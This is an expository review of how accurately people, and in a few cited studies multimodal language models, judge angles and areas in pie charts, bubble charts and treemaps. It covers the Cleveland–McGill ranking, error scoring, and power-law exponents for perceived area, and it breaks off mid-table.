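# Reading Values from Pie Charts and Area Encodings: How Accurately People and Multimodal Models Judge Angle and Area

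## What does a reader have to judge in a pie chart or a bubble chart?

A pie chart is a circle divided into slices, and the size of each slice shows one category's share of a total. A bubble chart places circles on a pair of axes and gives each circle an area proportional to a third quantity, so a plot of countries by income and life expectancy can also show their populations. A treemap divides a rectangle representing a total into smaller rectangles, each with an area proportional to its part. In all three, readers have to judge values from the sizes of the shapes unless the designer has printed the numbers beside them. The pie chart dates from 1801, when the Scottish engineer and writer William Playfair split a circle representing the Turkish Empire into sectors for its Asian, European and African lands (Spence, 2005, *No Humble Pie*).

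An encoding is the rule a chart uses to turn numbers into something visible, such as length, angle or area. The reader has to work back from what is visible to the number. The statisticians Cleveland and McGill (1984) named this reverse step graphical perception, in their paper of that title. The term covers only what a reader does by eye, so it excludes copying "30%" from a label or measuring an angle with a protractor. Cleveland and McGill therefore told the participants in their experiments to make "a quick visual judgment" and not to use a pencil or a finger as a ruler.

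Software now reads charts too, including multimodal language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which take both images and text as input and answer in text. In *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, Yang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.5 images of angles, circles and other shapes without any legend and asked it to estimate their sizes as numbers, much as psychologists have long asked people to do.

### The geometry of a slice

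In a pie chart, a slice that stands for 30% of the total has an angle of 0.30 × 360 = 108 degrees at the centre. Its outer arc takes up 30% of the circumference, and the slice covers 30% of the disc's area. On a pie with a radius of 5 cm, the arc is 9.4 cm out of 31.4 cm, and the area is 23.6 cm² out of 78.5 cm².

A pie slice with share p and radius r has an angle of 360p degrees, an arc of length 2πrp and an area of πr²p. Every slice of an ordinary pie has the same radius, so all three are proportional to p, and a reader who judged any one of them perfectly would get the right share. Cleveland and McGill guessed that people mainly judge the angle and that arc and area probably play some part. Skau and Kosara (2016) later tested this in *Arcs, Angles, or Areas* with charts that isolate each cue.

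Angle, arc length and area agree only if every slice has the same radius, and designers do not always keep the radius constant. Skau and Kosara collected examples from published infographics, including pies in which some slices extend further out than others. Suppose a designer extends the 30% slice from 5 cm to 6 cm. The angle is still 108 degrees, but the arc grows from 9.4 to 11.3 cm and the area from 23.6 to 33.9 cm², a 44% increase for the same value. A donut chart, which is a pie with a hole in the middle, causes a smaller problem. Its arcs and areas remain proportional to the data, but the angle is harder to see because the hole removes the point where the edges of a slice would meet.

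Even in an ordinary pie, the chord of a slice, which is the straight line between its two outer corners, is not proportional to the slice's share. Its length is 2r × sin(180p°), so on the 5 cm pie it is 4.5 cm for a 15% slice and 8.1 cm for a 30% slice. Beyond a 50% share the chord shrinks again, and a 70% slice has the same chord as a 30% slice.

### Circles and rectangles

In a bubble chart, only the area of each circle is proportional to the value. The area of a circle is πr², so a circle that stands for four times the value has four times the area but only twice the radius. If a circle with a radius of 1 cm stands for a country of 10 million people, a country of 40 million gets a radius of 2 cm. A reader who compares the widths of the two circles will conclude that the larger country has 20 million people, half the true figure.

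Cleveland and McGill observed that a circle has lengths as well as an area, so people may well judge its diameter or circumference instead of its area, particularly if someone tells them to. The problem dates back to the first pie chart. According to Spence, the plates on which Playfair drew it also show each European country as a circle with an area proportional to the country's land area.

A designer can mistakenly scale a bubble's radius, instead of its area, to the data. A value four times as large then gets a circle with sixteen times the area, and a reader who judges area accurately will overestimate the ratio by a factor of four. Readers therefore need to know whether radius or area represents the value, as well as judge the circles accurately. In a treemap, no single length represents the value. A tile of 2 by 6 cm and a tile of 3 by 4 cm represent the same value because both have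 an area of 12 cm², although their widths and heights differ.

### Three questions about one pie

The judgment also depends on what the reader wants to know. For example, a pie chart might show last year's smartphone sales for four makers, with 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D. The slices are labeled with letters but no numbers, and a note under the chart gives the total as 200 million phones.

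A ratio judgement is an estimate of what percentage one mark is of another, where a mark is any shape that stands for data, such as a slice or a circle. For example, if slice A stands for 40 and slice B for 30, B is 75% of A. Cleveland and McGill asked participants to make this kind of judgement. The participants saw pies of five slices, learned from the answer sheet which slice was the largest, and wrote down what percentage each of the other four was of that one.

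The question "What percentage of the whole pie is B's slice?" calls for a part-to-whole judgement, and the answer is 30%. Skau and Kosara asked this kind of question throughout ("What percentage of the whole is indicated below?"). Bailey and Gleicher (2025) also used it in *Anchoring and Alignment*, where they told people that the chart showed the phone sales of seven companies and asked for the share of the company shown in green.

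Answering "How many phones did B sell?" (60 million) requires value retrieval, which means using an axis or a legend to state the number that a mark stands for. *Low-Level Components of Analytic Activity in Information Visualization* (Amar, Eagan and Stasko, 2005) lists "Retrieve Value" among ten basic tasks distilled from 196 questions that students had written about data sets. One of its examples is finding the fuel mileage of a particular car.

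These questions are about the same slice, but they require different comparisons. To judge the share of the whole, the reader compares B with a full circle, which is the same in every pie and of which most people recognize a half and a quarter by sight. To judge the ratio, the reader compares B with another slice, whose size varies and which points in another direction. To find the number of phones, the reader has to estimate the share and then multiply, 0.30 × 200 million, so any error in the share carries over to the answer. Simkin and Hastie (1987), in *An Information-Processing Analysis of Graph Perception*, found that the type of chart people read best depends on the kind of judgement.

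A bubble chart does not show the whole, so to answer a part-to-whole question the reader has to add up all the circles mentally. To retrieve a value, the reader judges the ratio of a bubble to a legend circle of known value and multiplies that value by the ratio.

All of these questions have a single number as their answer. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) think this way of studying charts is mistaken. They argue that it assumes readers decode the marks back into values, whereas someone looking at a plot of many points seldom cares about any one of them and attends to the shape of the cloud. They add that the encoding does not alone determine what the image looks like, since the data and small design details change it too. Cleveland and McGill had already conceded that a table would beat any graph if exact numbers were the only aim. They assumed that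 encodings which permit accurate judgements also help people see patterns, and Reda and colleagues reject this assumption.

The objection about patterns seems weaker for a pie than for a scatterplot, because most people presumably use a pie to see how big a share is. The point about data is harder to dismiss. Slices of 25% and 23% use the same encoding, but only the 25% slice has a right angle at the centre.

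### How researchers score an answer

Anyone who wants to compare encodings needs a way to score wrong answers. The obvious measure is the number of percentage points by which an answer misses: a person who gives 34% for the 30% slice is 4 points off. Cleveland and McGill took the logarithm of that miss, after a small addition:

log absolute error = log2( |judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8 )

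Lower scores are better. They chose a logarithm because they cared about relative error, such as whether one kind of judgement produces errors twice as large as another. They used base 2 because the average errors in their data differed by factors well below ten. They added 1/8 to handle answers that are exact or nearly so. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so without the addition a few such answers would stretch the bottom of the scale out of proportion.

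| Miss in percentage points | Miss + 1/8 | Log absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.125 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 4.125 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 8.125 | 3.02 |
| 16 | 16.125 | 4.01 |

From 1 point upwards, each doubling of the miss adds roughly one unit to the score. Going from a perfect answer to a miss of 1 point adds more than three units, almost as much as going from 1 point to 16. Exact answers therefore lower an average considerably. This matters because people like round numbers; Cleveland and McGill noticed that their participants favoured multiples of five. Someone who answers "30" out of habit scores −3 if the true value is 30 and 1.09 if it is 32.

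The error in percentage points is 2 raised to the power of the score, minus 1/8. Pie slices in the 1984 experiment had an average score of 2.01, which is an error of about 3.9 points. Raising 2 to the difference between two scores gives the approximate ratio of their errors. Bars in that experiment scored 0.97 lower than slices, so the errors for slices were about 1.96 times as large.

The converted figure is a typical miss rather than the ordinary average. If one reader misses by 4 points twice and another misses by 1 point and then by 15, their average misses are 4 and 8 points, but both have a mean log score of 2.04, which converts to 4 points. The logarithm reduces the influence of occasional large misses. Cleveland and McGill reduced it further by taking the midmean (the average of the middle half of the scores) across participants for each judgement.

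Later researchers have mostly kept the formula but changed other parts of the method. *The Risks of Ranking*, a 2022 replication, used the formula unchanged but had each participant judge every combination of chart and true value 15 times instead of once, to see how much individuals vary.

 

*Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) applies the formula to models and compares their scores with those of Cleveland and McGill's 51 participants. Although its measure has "midmean" in the name, it averages over all trials, so a model's very wrong answers affect its score more than a person's did in 1984. Cleveland and McGill's follow-up study, *An experiment in graphical perception* (1986), dropped the logarithm and averaged only the errors between the 50th and 95th percentiles. Those averages describe the worse half of the answers, so they aren't comparable to a converted log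 score.

Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare, because the same misjudgment can produce different scores. Suppose a reader of the smartphone pie correctly judges A to be 40% but judges B to be 32% instead of 30%. On the part-to-whole question, the error is 2 percentage points, for a score of 1.09. On the ratio question, the same reader answers 32/40, or 80%, instead of 75%, and the error of 5 percentage points gives a score of 2.36.

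The formula also makes sense only if the answers are in percentage points. With fractions, answering 0.32 for 0.30 is an error of 0.02, which scores −2.79 and looks nearly perfect. Even an error of the entire pie would score only 0.17. Degrees inflate the score. A reader who correctly sees 108 degrees and writes "108" for the 30% slice misses by 78 and scores 6.29. Skau and Kosara excluded five participants with wildly inaccurate answers, three of whom had apparently answered in degrees. Yang and Chen had a related problem because GPT-5.5 gave its numbers for the shapes on an arbitrary scale. They divided the model's number for the target shape by its number for the reference shape, did the same with the true values, and multiplied both ratios by 100 before applying the formula.

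## How accurately do people judge angles and areas compared with lengths?

When people judge the ratio of two values, their errors are about twice as large with pie charts as with bar charts, and slightly larger still with circles. Cleveland and McGill measured the difference between pies and bars in 1984. In the same paper they proposed a ranking of encodings from most to least accurate, and that ranking has shaped design guidelines and chart-recommending software since. Later researchers have replicated the central result, but several of them doubt that the ranking is much use to designers.

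### The proposed order

Cleveland and McGill listed ten "elementary perceptual tasks", the basic visual judgements readers make to get numbers from a graph. They initially ranked the tasks by how accurately they expected people to perform them.

| Rank | Judgement | Where a reader makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position along a common scale | Tops of bars on one baseline |
| 2 | Position along identical scales that are not aligned | Points in separate panels of a figure |
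| 3 | Length, direction, angle | Upper segments of a stacked bar, slopes of lines, pie slices |
| 4 | Area | Circles in a bubble chart |
| 5 | Volume, curvature | Drawings of solid objects (for volume) |
| 6 | Shading, colour saturation | Shaded maps |

Cleveland and McGill tied tasks at three of the ranks because they had too little evidence to separate them. They based the order on their own reasoning, trials with various graphs, and psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perceived size, loudness or weight grows with the physical quantity. They ranked area below length because psychophysicists had found that people judge length with almost no bias but misjudge area systematically.

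Cleveland and McGill reserve "length" for marks that start in different places, such as the upper segments of a stacked bar. They treat reading an ordinary bar chart mainly as a judgement of position, because the bars share a baseline and a reader can compare their tops against a common scale. Someone who says that people read lengths better than angles probably has bar charts in mind, which belong in the first rank of this table rather than the third.

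Position on separate scales ranks above bare length because a scale gives the reader something extra to compare. For example, if two bars of 90 and 92 mm are drawn some distance apart, the 2% difference between them is hard to see. If each bar is drawn inside a 100 mm frame, the empty parts are 10 and 8 mm, so one is 25% longer than the other. By Weber's law, the smallest difference that people can reliably detect is a constant fraction of the size they are judging, so the difference is much easier to see in the empty parts than in the bars.

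### Pies, bars and stacked bars in 1984

To compare angle with position, Cleveland and McGill generated ten random sets of five numbers, all between 3 and 39, with each set adding up to 100. They showed each set to 54 people once as a bar chart and once as a pie chart. Each person judged four ratios per chart, making 80 judgements in total. The true ratios ranged from 10% to 99.7%. Excluding three people who had not followed the instructions left 51.

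The typical error was 3.9 percentage points for pies and 1.9 for bars. The published ratio of 1.96 comes from a difference of 0.97 between their log scores. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 0.79 to 1.15, which corresponds to errors 1.7 to 2.2 times as large on pies as on bars. People judged 40 ratios in both forms and were more accurate on average with the pie for three of them.

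Pies and bars differed much more in large errors than in typical ones. Of the 4,080 judgements, 219 missed by roughly 16 points or more, and 88% of those were about pies. Errors that large occurred in about 9% of pie judgements and a little over 1% of bar judgements, which matters to anyone who would tolerate an error of 4 points but not one of 20.

Part of the error in reading pie charts came from a consistent bias rather than scatter. People tended to underestimate the ratio of two slices, by about 2.4 points on average, especially when the true ratio was between 25% and 50%. Cleveland and McGill calculate that if everyone had made this error and no other, the error score for pie charts would still have been 1.36, worse than the 1.04 for bars.

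Their other experiment compared position with length. It had 55 participants, 51 of whom gave usable data, and most had already judged the pies. Each of the 50 graphs had two marked elements, and participants said which was smaller and what percentage it was of the larger. Ten ratios between 18% and 83% each appeared in five arrangements. In three arrangements the marked elements shared a baseline: neighbouring bars, the bottom segments of two stacked bars, or bars in two separate groups. In the other two they had no common baseline, because they were either the top segments of two stacked bars or adjacent segments of one stacked bar.

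| What people compared | Judgement | Log score | Typical miss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pie experiment* | | | |
| Bars in a bar chart | Position | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| Slices of a pie | Angle | 2.01 | 3.9 |
| *Stacked-bar experiment* | | | |
| Elements on one baseline, best and worst arrangement | Position | 1.40 and 1.85 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| Top segments of two stacked bars | Length | 2.36 | 5.0 |
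| Two segments of the same bar | Length | 2.72 | 6.5 |

The gap between the worst position score and the better length score is 0.51, a factor of 1.4. Between the best position score and the worse length score it is 1.32, a factor of 2.5. Hence the published claim that position is 1.4 to 2.5 times as accurate as length. (At one point the paper turns this into errors "40%-250% larger", but a factor of 2.5 is 150% larger.)

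The 1984 data do not settle whether people judge angles less accurately than lengths. In the last column, the average error is 3.9 points for pies and 5 or more for stacked segments, but Cleveland and McGill warn against comparing averages across the two experiments, because the true percentages differed and the size of the error depends on them. Even for position judgments, the average error was 1.9 points in one experiment and as high as 3.5 in the other. The data contain nothing about area, because neither experiment asked people to compare circles by size.

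In the stacked-bar experiment, errors grew as the distance between two elements on a common baseline increased, from neighbouring bars to elements 5.6 cm apart. Cleveland and McGill therefore suggested replacing the task "position along a common scale" with a range of tasks that get harder with distance. They also argued that a bar chart or dot chart can always show the data in a pie chart, so neither pie charts nor stacked bars should be used.

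### Bare shapes, circles and treemaps

Cleveland and McGill tested area judgements two years later, in 1986, using seven kinds of simple stimuli instead of charts: dots on a common scale, dots on separate scales, lines, angles, sloping lines, circles and irregular blobs. Each sheet had a standard shape in the upper left corner and three others, and participants wrote down what percentage of the standard each of the three was. The true answers ranged from 17.5% to 87.5%. There were 127 participants (24 high school students, 60 college students and 43 technically trained professionals), and each made 210 judgements.

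People judged the two kinds of position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope at roughly the same level, and finally area. Technical training made no visible difference, as in 1984. Distance from the standard and time in the session affected judgements of circles and blobs the most. Errors on these shapes grew by about 2.6 points when the shape was furthest from the standard, and rose gradually during the session, presumably because these judgements were the most difficult. Cleveland and McGill point out that Croxton and Stein had found the same order for length, area and volume in 1932.

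Cleveland and McGill avoided angles of 90 and 180 degrees because people judge them very accurately. That is sensible for measuring angle perception in general, but slices close to a quarter or a half are common in real pies, so the 1986 results may make pies with such slices look harder to read than they are.

Both studies used paper and recruited locally. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the stacked-bar experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They collected up to 50 answers per chart at five cents each, from people using their own screens. The ranking of the five arrangements was the same as before, although people judged the stacked segments more accurately than in 1984.

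Heer and Bostock also added pies and bubble charts in the same format, so angle, length and area could be compared in one experiment. People judged angle and area significantly less accurately than position, and area less accurately than angle. The results did not support the theoretical prediction that people would also judge angle less accurately than length. People had judged length more accurately than angle in the 1986 experiment with bare shapes, so the order of these two seems to depend on how researchers draw the marks.

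A follow-up with 24 people per image tested pairs of rectangles, shown either alone or inside a treemap of 24 tiles. On average, people judged rectangles about as accurately as circles, and the extra tiles in the treemap did not measurably reduce accuracy. Heer and Bostock tested every combination of the width-to-height ratios 2:3, 1:1 and 3:2, and surprisingly, people did worst when both rectangles were squares. This counts against the standard treemap algorithms, which are designed to make every tile as square as possible.

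Heer and Bostock suggest that people compare the sides of the rectangles instead of their areas. If one square has half the area of another, its side is 71% as long, so someone who compares sides will answer 71% instead of 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because an oblong with half the area of another of the same shape also has sides 71% as long, and comparing sides should mislead people just as badly there. Heer and Bostock call for more experiments before anyone builds a model on the result.

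### Do individual readers share the ranking?

All the scores so far describe an average reader. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues examined how many readers resemble that average. Their 109 online participants each judged 1,200 ratios in bar charts, stacked bars, pies and bubble charts, which took nearly three hours per person and produced 130,800 judgements. The repeated questions let the researchers estimate each person's accuracy and consistency with each chart type, whereas earlier studies could mostly estimate only group performance.

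The averages agreed with those from 1984 and 2010. People read bars most accurately, followed by pies, stacked bars and bubbles in roughly that order, though the last three were so close that the researchers saw no good case for ranking any of them second. Those three differed by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, while the expected difference between two people was larger, at 1.5 to 3 points. On some chart types, the best readers beat the average participant by up to 5 points, and the worst fell short by up to 20.

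On average, people did best with bars and second best with pies, but around 20 to 25% consistently did better with some other chart than with bars. *The Risks of Ranking* estimates that fewer than 40% of people follow the average order.

That last figure should be compared with chance. Only two of the 24 possible orders of four charts put bars first and pies second, so if people's rankings were random, the share would be about 8%. Davis and colleagues also chose pies, stacked bars and bubbles because earlier studies had found them similar on average, and they wanted to catch people who depart from the ranking. With three charts so close, we should expect individual rankings to vary a lot. The result is evidence against any firm order among those three. It is much weaker evidence against ranking bars first, because at least three quarters of the participants read bars as well as or better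 than any other chart.

People who were good at reading one chart also tended to be good at reading the others, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Switching charts therefore gives the weakest readers only limited help, since many of them will struggle with the replacement too.

### Other tasks and whole images

The ranking comes from judgements of the ratio between two marks, but people do many other things with charts. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested memory. They showed students two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and, after a quarter-second blank, had them use a mouse to redraw the values. The values appeared as bars, line charts, shades of grey, misaligned bars, circles or tilted line segments. The researchers analysed 28,602 redrawn marks from 49 students.

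The old ranking did not hold even with two marks, and the new order changed with the number of marks and the measure of success. Answers for circles, for instance, were fairly consistent but biased. The number of marks had roughly ten times as much influence as the encoding. The probability that a typical participant was more consistent with two marks than with eight was 0.99, for an average encoding and an average value. McColeman and colleagues conclude that designers should be sceptical of a ranking based on ratios between two values.

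It is less clear what these results show about angle and area in particular. Participants set the tilt of a segment by dragging the mouse up and down, which is far less natural than dragging up the top of a bar. When the true tilt was 180 degrees, nearly half of the responses stayed at the default of about zero, because a flat segment looks the same at both angles, and the researchers had to recode those values. In addition, one group of students worked with bars, shades and line charts, while another worked with circles, misaligned bars and tilted segments. McColeman and colleagues acknowledge that the way of responding probably affected the results. Although the ranking changed, bars and misaligned bars generally led to less bias and smaller errors, which is close to what a designer would have expected from the old ranking.

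Reda and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the encoding alone does not determine the image the eye receives. Their best example is colour. Hue ranks among the worst encodings for quantities, and researchers have long warned against rainbow colour scales. But when people had to pick the odd one out of four coloured maps, the rainbow scale worked best if the odd map differed in its overall distribution, while a single-hue scale worked best if it differed in a small local feature, even though the task and the type of data were the same.

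Instead of further rankings, Reda and colleagues propose computer models of early vision that take the picture itself as input. The model they tested on scatterplots applies filters that respond to edges of different orientations and sizes, then reduces the responses to about a thousand summary numbers. They trained a simple classifier on those numbers to tell which of two scatterplots showed the stronger correlation. Although the training used no human answers, the smallest differences in correlation that the classifier could reliably detect closely matched those of human participants in an earlier study. Like people, it became more sensitive as the correlations grew stronger.

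The match is impressive but covers only one chart and one question, and the model cannot yet predict how people will read a pie chart. Reda and colleagues say that the model does not account for working memory or attention, that its classifier must be retrained for each new design and task, and that it has not yet been shown to tell good designs from bad ones.

The 1984 data do lend some support to their general point. In the pie experiment, Cleveland and McGill found that errors on pies varied with the true ratio, while errors on bars hardly did. A single score for "angle" therefore hides how much people's accuracy depends on which slices a pie contains.

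### What can be said for the ranking

Cleveland and McGill called their ranking a tentative first step, expected others to revise it, and wrote that designers must combine it with judgement. They also stated that their results strictly hold only for the kinds of graph they had tested. Critics sometimes suggest that they claimed more than this, but much of the later criticism concerns how others used the ranking, as a general law about which charts work.

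People estimate what percentage one value is of another more accurately, on average, from bars than from pies or circles. A 1984 study found this for pies on paper, and a 2010 study found it for both pies and circles on people's own screens. *The Risks of Ranking* found it again for both, and its estimates for bars were essentially identical to those of the two earlier studies. Few findings in this literature have held up under such different conditions. Objections about memory or about patterns in a cloud of points don't affect this finding, because they concern other tasks.

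Newer evidence supports the two ends of the order. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 105 online participants one mark at a time in a square frame, without axes, labels or neighbouring marks. Participants estimated the mark's size as a percentage of the maximum, or its slant in degrees. Position, shown as a point on a line, gave the best results. The typical error was about 11 percentage points for the length of a centred line and about 19 for the area of a square. Only luminance did worse than area.

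People judged tilt, the slant of a single line, surprisingly well, with a typical miss of about 9 points. Lee and colleagues found it statistically equivalent to position. They infer that people are good at judging angles, and that pies do badly because a slice also shows an area and an arc that compete for attention. But the slant of one line against the horizontal is closer to what Cleveland and McGill called direction than to the angle between the two edges of a slice, which need not be horizontal. The scoring also makes the result look stronger than it is. Lee and colleagues applied the log formula to fractions between 0 and 1, where the added 1/8 equals 12.5 percentage points and hides small misses. Their margin for equivalence is also wide enough to treat typical misses of 9 and 12 points as equivalent.

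The same participants also did tasks that didn't involve estimating values, and the order of the encodings changed. When people saw an image for a tenth of a second and had to say whether one mark differed from the rest, area gave the highest detection rate and length only a moderate one, although Lee and colleagues suspect that other cues in the images raised the rate for area. Readers of a bubble chart may therefore spot the outsized bubble at once but still be far off when they estimate how much bigger it is.

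The evidence for the middle of the ranking is weak. Length beat angle with bare shapes in 1986, the two were indistinguishable in charts in 2010, and a slanted line did slightly better than a centred one in 2026. There is good evidence for replacing a pie with a bar chart when readers need to compare slices, but very little for replacing it with a stacked bar. Pies also do much better than their rank implies when readers need to judge a slice's share of the whole.

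## Why do people underestimate differences in area?

People judge areas less accurately than lengths, and they tend to underestimate large differences in area. A circle with four times the area of its neighbour looks about three times as large to the average person, and many people would call it twice as large. Psychologists describe this underestimation with the exponent of a power law. The exponent varies with how the experimenter asks the question, and there are several competing explanations for why it is usually below 1.

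### Magnitude estimation and the power law

The standard way to measure how large something looks is magnitude estimation, a method associated with the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (1958) describes two versions. In one, the experimenter shows a circle and calls its size 10. Participants then see other circles in irregular order and give each a number in proportion to how large it looks, so a circle that looks half as large gets a 5. In the other version, the experimenter assigns no number and participants choose their own scale. Stevens advised experimenters to use medians, because an occasional participant may give numbers extremely far from the rest of the group's.

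Stevens found that for quantities like loudness, brightness and length, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. If doubling the area of a small circle makes it look 1.6 times as large, doubling the area of a big circle also makes it look 1.6 times as large. A relation with this property is a power law:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^a

The constant k depends only on the scale of numbers a participant uses, and it cancels out when we compare two shapes. The perceived ratio of two sizes is therefore their actual ratio raised to the power a. People see ratios accurately when a is 1, and see large ratios as smaller than they are when a is below 1. To find a, researchers plot the logarithm of the answers against the logarithm of the true sizes and measure the slope of the line. Yang and Chen used the same kind of fit on GPT-5.5's answers.

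Stevens and Galanter measured an exponent of 1.00 for line length in 1957, and Stevens and Guirao measured 0.70 for area in 1963, according to the list in Poulton (1967), *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents*. Reference tables such as the one on RIT's teaching page *Stevens' Power Law* give 0.70 as the exponent for "visual area", but Stevens and Guirao used squares. For circles, the psychologist Martha Teghtsoonian obtained 0.76 in 1965 when she asked for "size" and 1.03 when she asked for "area", as Macmillan, Moschetto and colleagues (1974) report in *Size judgment*. The cartographer James Flannery gave an exponent of 0.87 for circles in 1971.

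| Shape and question | Exponent | How a shape four times as large looks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines (Stevens and Galanter) | 1.00 | 4.0 times as large |
| Squares (Stevens and Guirao) | 0.70 | 2.6 times |
| Circles, "size" (Teghtsoonian) | 0.76 | 2.9 times |
| Circles (Flannery) | 0.87 | 3.3 times |
| Circles, "area" (Teghtsoonian) | 1.03 | 4.2 times |

The last column is 4 raised to the exponent. With Flannery's exponent of 0.87, this is 3.34, so a bubble for 40 million people looks like it represents about 33 million when it is next to a bubble for 10 million. With an exponent of 0.7, it looks like about 26 million.

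The same bias appears as an overestimate when people judge what percentage the smaller area is of the larger, as they do in most chart experiments. The correct answer for the two circles is 25%, but an exponent of 0.87 predicts an answer of 30% and an exponent of 0.7 predicts 38%.

### Bias and noise

Bias is an error that most answers share, and noise is the scatter between answers. Suppose four people estimate a small circle's area as a percentage of a larger circle's, and the correct answer is 25%. Answers of 37, 38, 38 and 39 are strongly biased but have little noise. If the answers are 10, 20, 30 and 40, they vary widely but have no bias, because their average is exactly 25.

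The power law describes bias, because researchers fit it to the typical answer at each size. Its exponent doesn't measure how far answers spread around that typical value. Stevens separated bias from spread by classifying psychophysical measurements as measures of location, such as a median, or measures of variability. The log absolute error combines the two. In the example above, the first group misses by 13 points on average and the second by 10, so an error score would make the two groups look much alike. A designer can in principle correct a bias that everyone shares by resizing the circles, but resizing can't remove scatter.

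People's judgments of circle area are both biased and noisy. Macmillan and colleagues report that the correlation between the logarithm of the true area and the logarithm of one person's answers averaged 0.979. Because the circles ranged from 0.87 to 156 cm², even a correlation this high leaves single answers scattered around the person's own curve by roughly a quarter in either direction. Someone with an exponent of 0.7 would typically judge a circle four times as large to be 2.6 times as large, with most answers between 2.1 and 3.3. The bias, a drop from 4 to 2.6, is only somewhat larger than the noise.

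Cleveland and McGill's 1986 results also suggest that bias does not fully explain the errors. If it did, people would do worst when the smaller area is about a third of the larger, where a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 0.87 departs furthest from the true ratio. Cleveland and McGill examined eleven sets of judgements, two of them about areas. Errors peaked above 50% in ten of the eleven sets, and the median peak was at 61%. At least one of the two area curves therefore peaked well away from the ratio the power law predicts. Their error measure averages the worse half of the answers, so it probably picks up more noise than a median would.

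### Judging a width in place of an area

The simplest explanation for the bias is that people judge a circle's diameter, or a square's side, instead of its area. Width grows with the square root of area, so someone who judged width perfectly and reported it as size would have an exponent of exactly 0.5.

Some people judge a linear dimension instead of area. Macmillan and colleagues asked 16 students to judge the apparent size of circles and interviewed them afterwards. Ten said they had judged a linear dimension, and their average exponents were between 0.55 and 0.59. The other six had averages between 0.69 and 0.88. The researchers excluded another twelve people from their two experiments for judging a linear dimension despite explicit instructions to do something else.

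Teghtsoonian's exponent of 1.03 for "area" fits the same explanation. Her participants reported that they had estimated a linear dimension and squared it. People judge length with almost no bias, so squaring a judged length gives an exponent close to 1. The result is therefore very little evidence that people see areas correctly, though it is good evidence that they can judge widths well.

In 1932, the economist Frederick Croxton and the psychologist Harold Stein compared how accurately people judge bars, squares, circles and cubes. Participants judged what percentage one figure was of another, for percentages between 2 and 90. In Cleveland and McGill's summary, accuracy fell from lengths to areas to volumes, and errors rose and then fell with the true percentage, as they did in the 1986 experiment. We would expect this order if people judge by edge length, because only one dimension of a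 bar matters, while a cube with eight times the volume of another has edges only twice as long. However, accuracy here combines bias and noise, and any theory in which extra dimensions make the judgement harder would predict the same order.

Most measured exponents for area are well above 0.5, the value we would expect if everyone judged width instead of area. This is partly because averages combine people who judge widths with people who don't. But the students who said they had not judged widths still had exponents below 1, so something else must make them underestimate differences in area.

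People may underestimate differences in area because they only partly correct a simpler comparison. Krider and colleagues (2001), in *Pizzas*, modelled how shoppers compare the areas of products and proposed that shoppers trade accuracy for less effort, which leads to systematic errors that depend on shape and size. If people start by comparing widths, know that this is too simple, and adjust their answer only part of the way, their exponents will fall between 0.5 and 1, as most measured exponents do. However, any exponent in that range is compatible with this account until someone measures how far people adjust.

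### Packing copies and adding sides

The students who did not judge widths generally told Macmillan and colleagues that they had imagined how many copies of the smaller circle would fit into the larger one. Circles leave gaps when packed together, and this alone makes people underestimate the difference in area. Three copies of a circle just fit into a circle with 4.6 times its area, so someone who counts copies without overlapping them will answer 3 instead of 4.6. Macmillan and colleagues calculated that this strategy would produce an exponent of 0.73, close to what many experiments have found.

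I doubt that this attractive explanation accounts for much of the underestimation. Most of the students said they had allowed for the gaps, which is evidence against it.

Squares are a further difficulty because their exponents are also about 0.7 in several of the studies that Macmillan and colleagues list, even though four copies of a square fill a larger square with no gaps.

Yousif and Keil (2019), in *The Additive-Area Heuristic*, propose a different shortcut: people add a shape's height and width instead of multiplying them. Treemap tiles of 2 by 6 cm and 3 by 4 cm have equal areas, but their sums are 8 and 7, so the longer tile should look larger. A square of 4 by 4 cm also has a sum of 8, so it should look the same size as the 2 by 6 cm tile, though its area is a third larger. Yousif and Keil report that when they controlled for these sums, people could not tell displays apart by their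 true area. A follow-up, *Judgments of spatial extent are fundamentally illusory* (2020), used displays matched in number and other confounding dimensions, and the sums still explained people's judgements.

A reader who follows this rule would overestimate the total area of a group of small bubbles compared with one big bubble. For example, four circles with a radius of 1 cm have the same combined area as one circle with a radius of 2 cm, but their heights and widths add up to twice as much.

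Adding height and width does not explain the exponents in the table, though. For a circle, that sum is twice the diameter, so someone who reported it would have an exponent of 0.5, the same as someone who reported only the width. The heuristic therefore better explains why shapes with equal areas look unequal than why a circle four times as large looks only three times as large. Taken literally, it also fails for very thin shapes, because a hairline 8 cm long has nearly the same sum as the 4 cm square but almost no area.

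The evidence on shape is mixed. Pisu and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in the Perceived Area of Shapes*, mention a 1969 study in which elongated rectangles looked no larger than less elongated ones, which counts against the adding rule. They also note that a square looks larger when it stands on one corner. Turning it this way makes it 41% wider without changing the length of its sides, so the effect supports the idea that people judge overall width or height. They divide the existing theories into those that blame a single feature, such as height or compactness, and those in which people combine several features by the wrong rule.

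### What the experimenter asks and shows

Teghtsoonian's two exponents came from circles with the same range of sizes, so the exponent probably rose from 0.76 to 1.03 because the instructions changed from "size" to "area". Macmillan and colleagues studied another influence, whether a reference circle stays in view. In their second experiment, 48 students judged circles projected on a screen. Half could see the reference circle throughout, and the others had to remember it.

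| Reference circle | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| From memory | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

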